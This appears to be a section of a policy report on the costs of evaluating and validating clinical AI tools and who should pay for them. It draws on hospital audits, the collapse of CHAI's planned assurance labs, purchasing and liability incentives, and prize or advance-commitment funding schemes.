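The most detailed costs come from Canvas Medical, whose software writes notes from recorded consultations. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing rubrics for 823 cases. A companion paper, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), values this time at $100 an hour. At that rate, the total is $91,900, or $112 a case, compared with $1,500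 for writing and reviewing each case in the medical test.

The cases were cheap because most already existed. Extracting each of the 736 real consultations from recordings cost 43 cents. Testing each new version of the software then cost about $3,600 in computing. Several authors work for Canvas Medical. The clinicians based their rubrics partly on differences between the software's own notes, so the rubrics may miss mistakes that appear in every version.

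Hospitals' own figures vary widely. Stanford's hospital system spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. At $150 an hour, that's about $8,600 per model. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that hospital staff told him properly vetting a complex algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000.

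Much of that larger sum may go to installing the tool rather than testing it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $200,000 for fitting a single model into a hospital's work, so an assessment that prevents a poor purchase can pay for itself. The paper's Stanford team had enough staff for about one assessment a month. Only two of the first six tools it assessed went ahead. One of the others, an alert for a type of heart attack, would have affected only about 150 patients a year.

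#### When a local result doesn't transfer

One hospital's evaluation results may mislead another. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's building and equipment. Results can also become outdated within one hospital. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a University of Pennsylvania algorithm got seven percentage points worse at predicting which cancer patients would die, so it failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to discuss patients' wishes.

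Hospitals don't each need to do all the work themselves. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals rely on state licences instead of re-examining every doctor they hire. Suppose 100 hospitals would each spend $300,000 vetting the same tool, or $30 million in total. If half of that work is the same at every hospital, doing that half once would cut the total to about $15.2 million.

The local half could be smaller still for a tool like the note writer. At $112 each, 100 local cases would cost about $11,000. If 95% of the tool's notes were acceptable on the shared test, 100 cases would very probably be enough to detect a fall to 85% locally. They would be too few to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes, so the shared test would have to be much larger. This split would help small hospitals most, and nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds.

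#### The shared laboratories that never opened

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit with thousands of members, tried to organise such sharing. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI before hospitals bought it, and later planned about 30 of them. Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and other founding members pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

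About 80 people from CHAI member organisations discussed the plan for AI assurance labs in October 2024 but hadn't settled who would pay. Hospitals were already bearing the cost of testing. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that some participants expected AI companies to raise their prices and demand a stamp of approval if they paid instead. Hospitals might therefore pay either way, but a separate testing fee is easier to inspect than a higher software price and can go to a tester the AI company didn't choose.

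The network collapsed in early 2025. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, said the organization's members cared more about monitoring AI tools after installing them than about testing them before buying them. One large hospital system told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI had already changed course when, in October 2025, federal health officials accused it of trying to act as a regulator and refused to make taxpayers fund its laboratories.

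A smaller version did open in 2025, when a company called BeeKeeperAI began testing heart failure algorithms on data from two medical schools. It can't provide local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. CHAI has also planned a registry where hospitals would share monitoring results, which might be more useful than another laboratory. In Britain, for example, local evaluations vary in quality and rarely get published, according to the head of the Health Foundation, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*.

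Drug companies shared the cost of questionnaires through the Critical Path Institute, so joint funding can work. CHAI announced 30 laboratories, and its experience suggests that organisers should first find out what members will pay for.

### Creating demand without public funding

#### Purchasing rules

Hospitals could refuse to buy any AI tool that lacks a validated score for its intended use. If ten hospital groups that each spend $500,000 a year on an AI note-writing tool adopted this rule, $5 million in annual sales would depend on having such a score. Developers would then have a strong reason to help pay for a test.

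Renewal rules could create demand for evaluations every year. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, argue that hospitals should renew a tool only if it improves care compared with working without it. They also want hospitals to count costs missing from the vendor's bill, including validation and monitoring. One hospital system gave more than 2,400 clinicians a note-writing tool at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to support it.

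A purchasing rule can backfire if no good test exists, because developers will use the cheapest test that satisfies the contract. The rule should therefore specify the evidence required, such as a human baseline and a check by outside doctors, instead of naming a benchmark that may soon be out of date. It should also give developers time to obtain that evidence. Otherwise, only the largest developers will be able to sell.

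#### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits could have a similar effect. In guidance published in September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, advised hospitals to get validation data from AI companies and test tools on local patients. Palmieri and colleagues think this guidance will influence what courts accept as reasonable care. A hospital that skipped testing would then be easier to sue. Courts might excuse a small hospital that couldn't afford to comply, but that would leave its patients with less protection.

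Accreditation would be a stronger incentive, because US hospitals need it to bill insurers. The Joint Commission hadn't made its AI guidance an accreditation requirement when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certification, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

A malpractice insurer could also charge less to hospitals that use validated tools. A hospital that pays $2 million a year for cover would save $20,000 with a 1% discount. The insurer could compare claims across its customers to see whether tools with better scores cause less harm, which would be evidence of criterion validity. But malpractice claims can take years to settle, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model.

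### Prizes and advance commitments

A prize for a finished, validated test would pay only for success, but each team would have to fund its own work and might lose. If four teams each spent $1.87 million on a medical test and had equal chances of winning, the prize would have to be about $7.5 million for them to break even on average. Academic groups and small charities could rarely take that risk.

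Paying for pilots first would be cheaper. Ten teams could each write and review 20 sample cases for $30,000, or $300,000 in total. Outside doctors would choose the best pilot, and the sponsor would pay that team to build the full test. The pilots and the full test would together cost about $2.2 million, plus the outside doctors' time.

Existing AI competitions mostly reward something other than validation. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, attracted about a thousand contributors with a $500,000 prize pool, an average of about $500 each. IFP notes that the full cost was much higher. Kevin Frazier's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, in The Regulatory Review, proposes a benchmark of socially useful goals, such as detecting diabetic eye disease with more than 95% accuracy. Foundations, governments and AI companies would fund it together. The benchmark could encourage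 better products, but a sponsor would still have to pay for evidence that high scores lead to better care.

In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay for a test if someone builds one that meets agreed standards. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. A medical AI test would become outdated much faster than a vaccine, so its buyers would also have to commit to paying for upkeep.

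Suppose 50 hospital groups wanted the medical test for five years and split the cost equally. Building it would cost $1.87 million, and four years of new cases and two permanent staff would add $3.66 million. Each group would pay about $111,000, or $22,000 a year, which is close to the saving from the insurance discount above.

Each promise could be conditional on all 50 groups signing, so that no hospital would risk paying alone. Some might still refuse to sign, hoping to read the published scores for free, so the builder could offer members extras such as results for each medical specialty or help with local checks. The builder would also need a loan or grant to cover construction, because the hospitals wouldn't pay until an independent referee had approved the test.

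### Matching costs to payers

The table divides the cost of the medical test by who benefits from each part and whose funding is likely to last. Developers appear in every row, but they should pay through a body that chooses the testers.

| Cost | Size for the medical test | Payers with the best claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $1.87 million | Developers; governments if the subject is classified or the test has no buyers | Developers profit from the product, and governments can fund what nobody can sell |
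| Outcome study | $460,000–2.3 million for the smaller trial of patient harm | Philanthropies and public research funders for the first study; developers for later studies of their own products | The first study helps everyone judge the test, while later ones mostly help one company |
| Running | About $137 per model with an automated grader, or $18,750 with doctors | Developers for each new model; buyers for local checks | Developers decide when to change the model, and buyers know their own patients or clients |
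| Upkeep | About $916,000 a year, including two staff | Developers and buyers, through annual fees | They use the scores every year, while grants and public budgets may stop |
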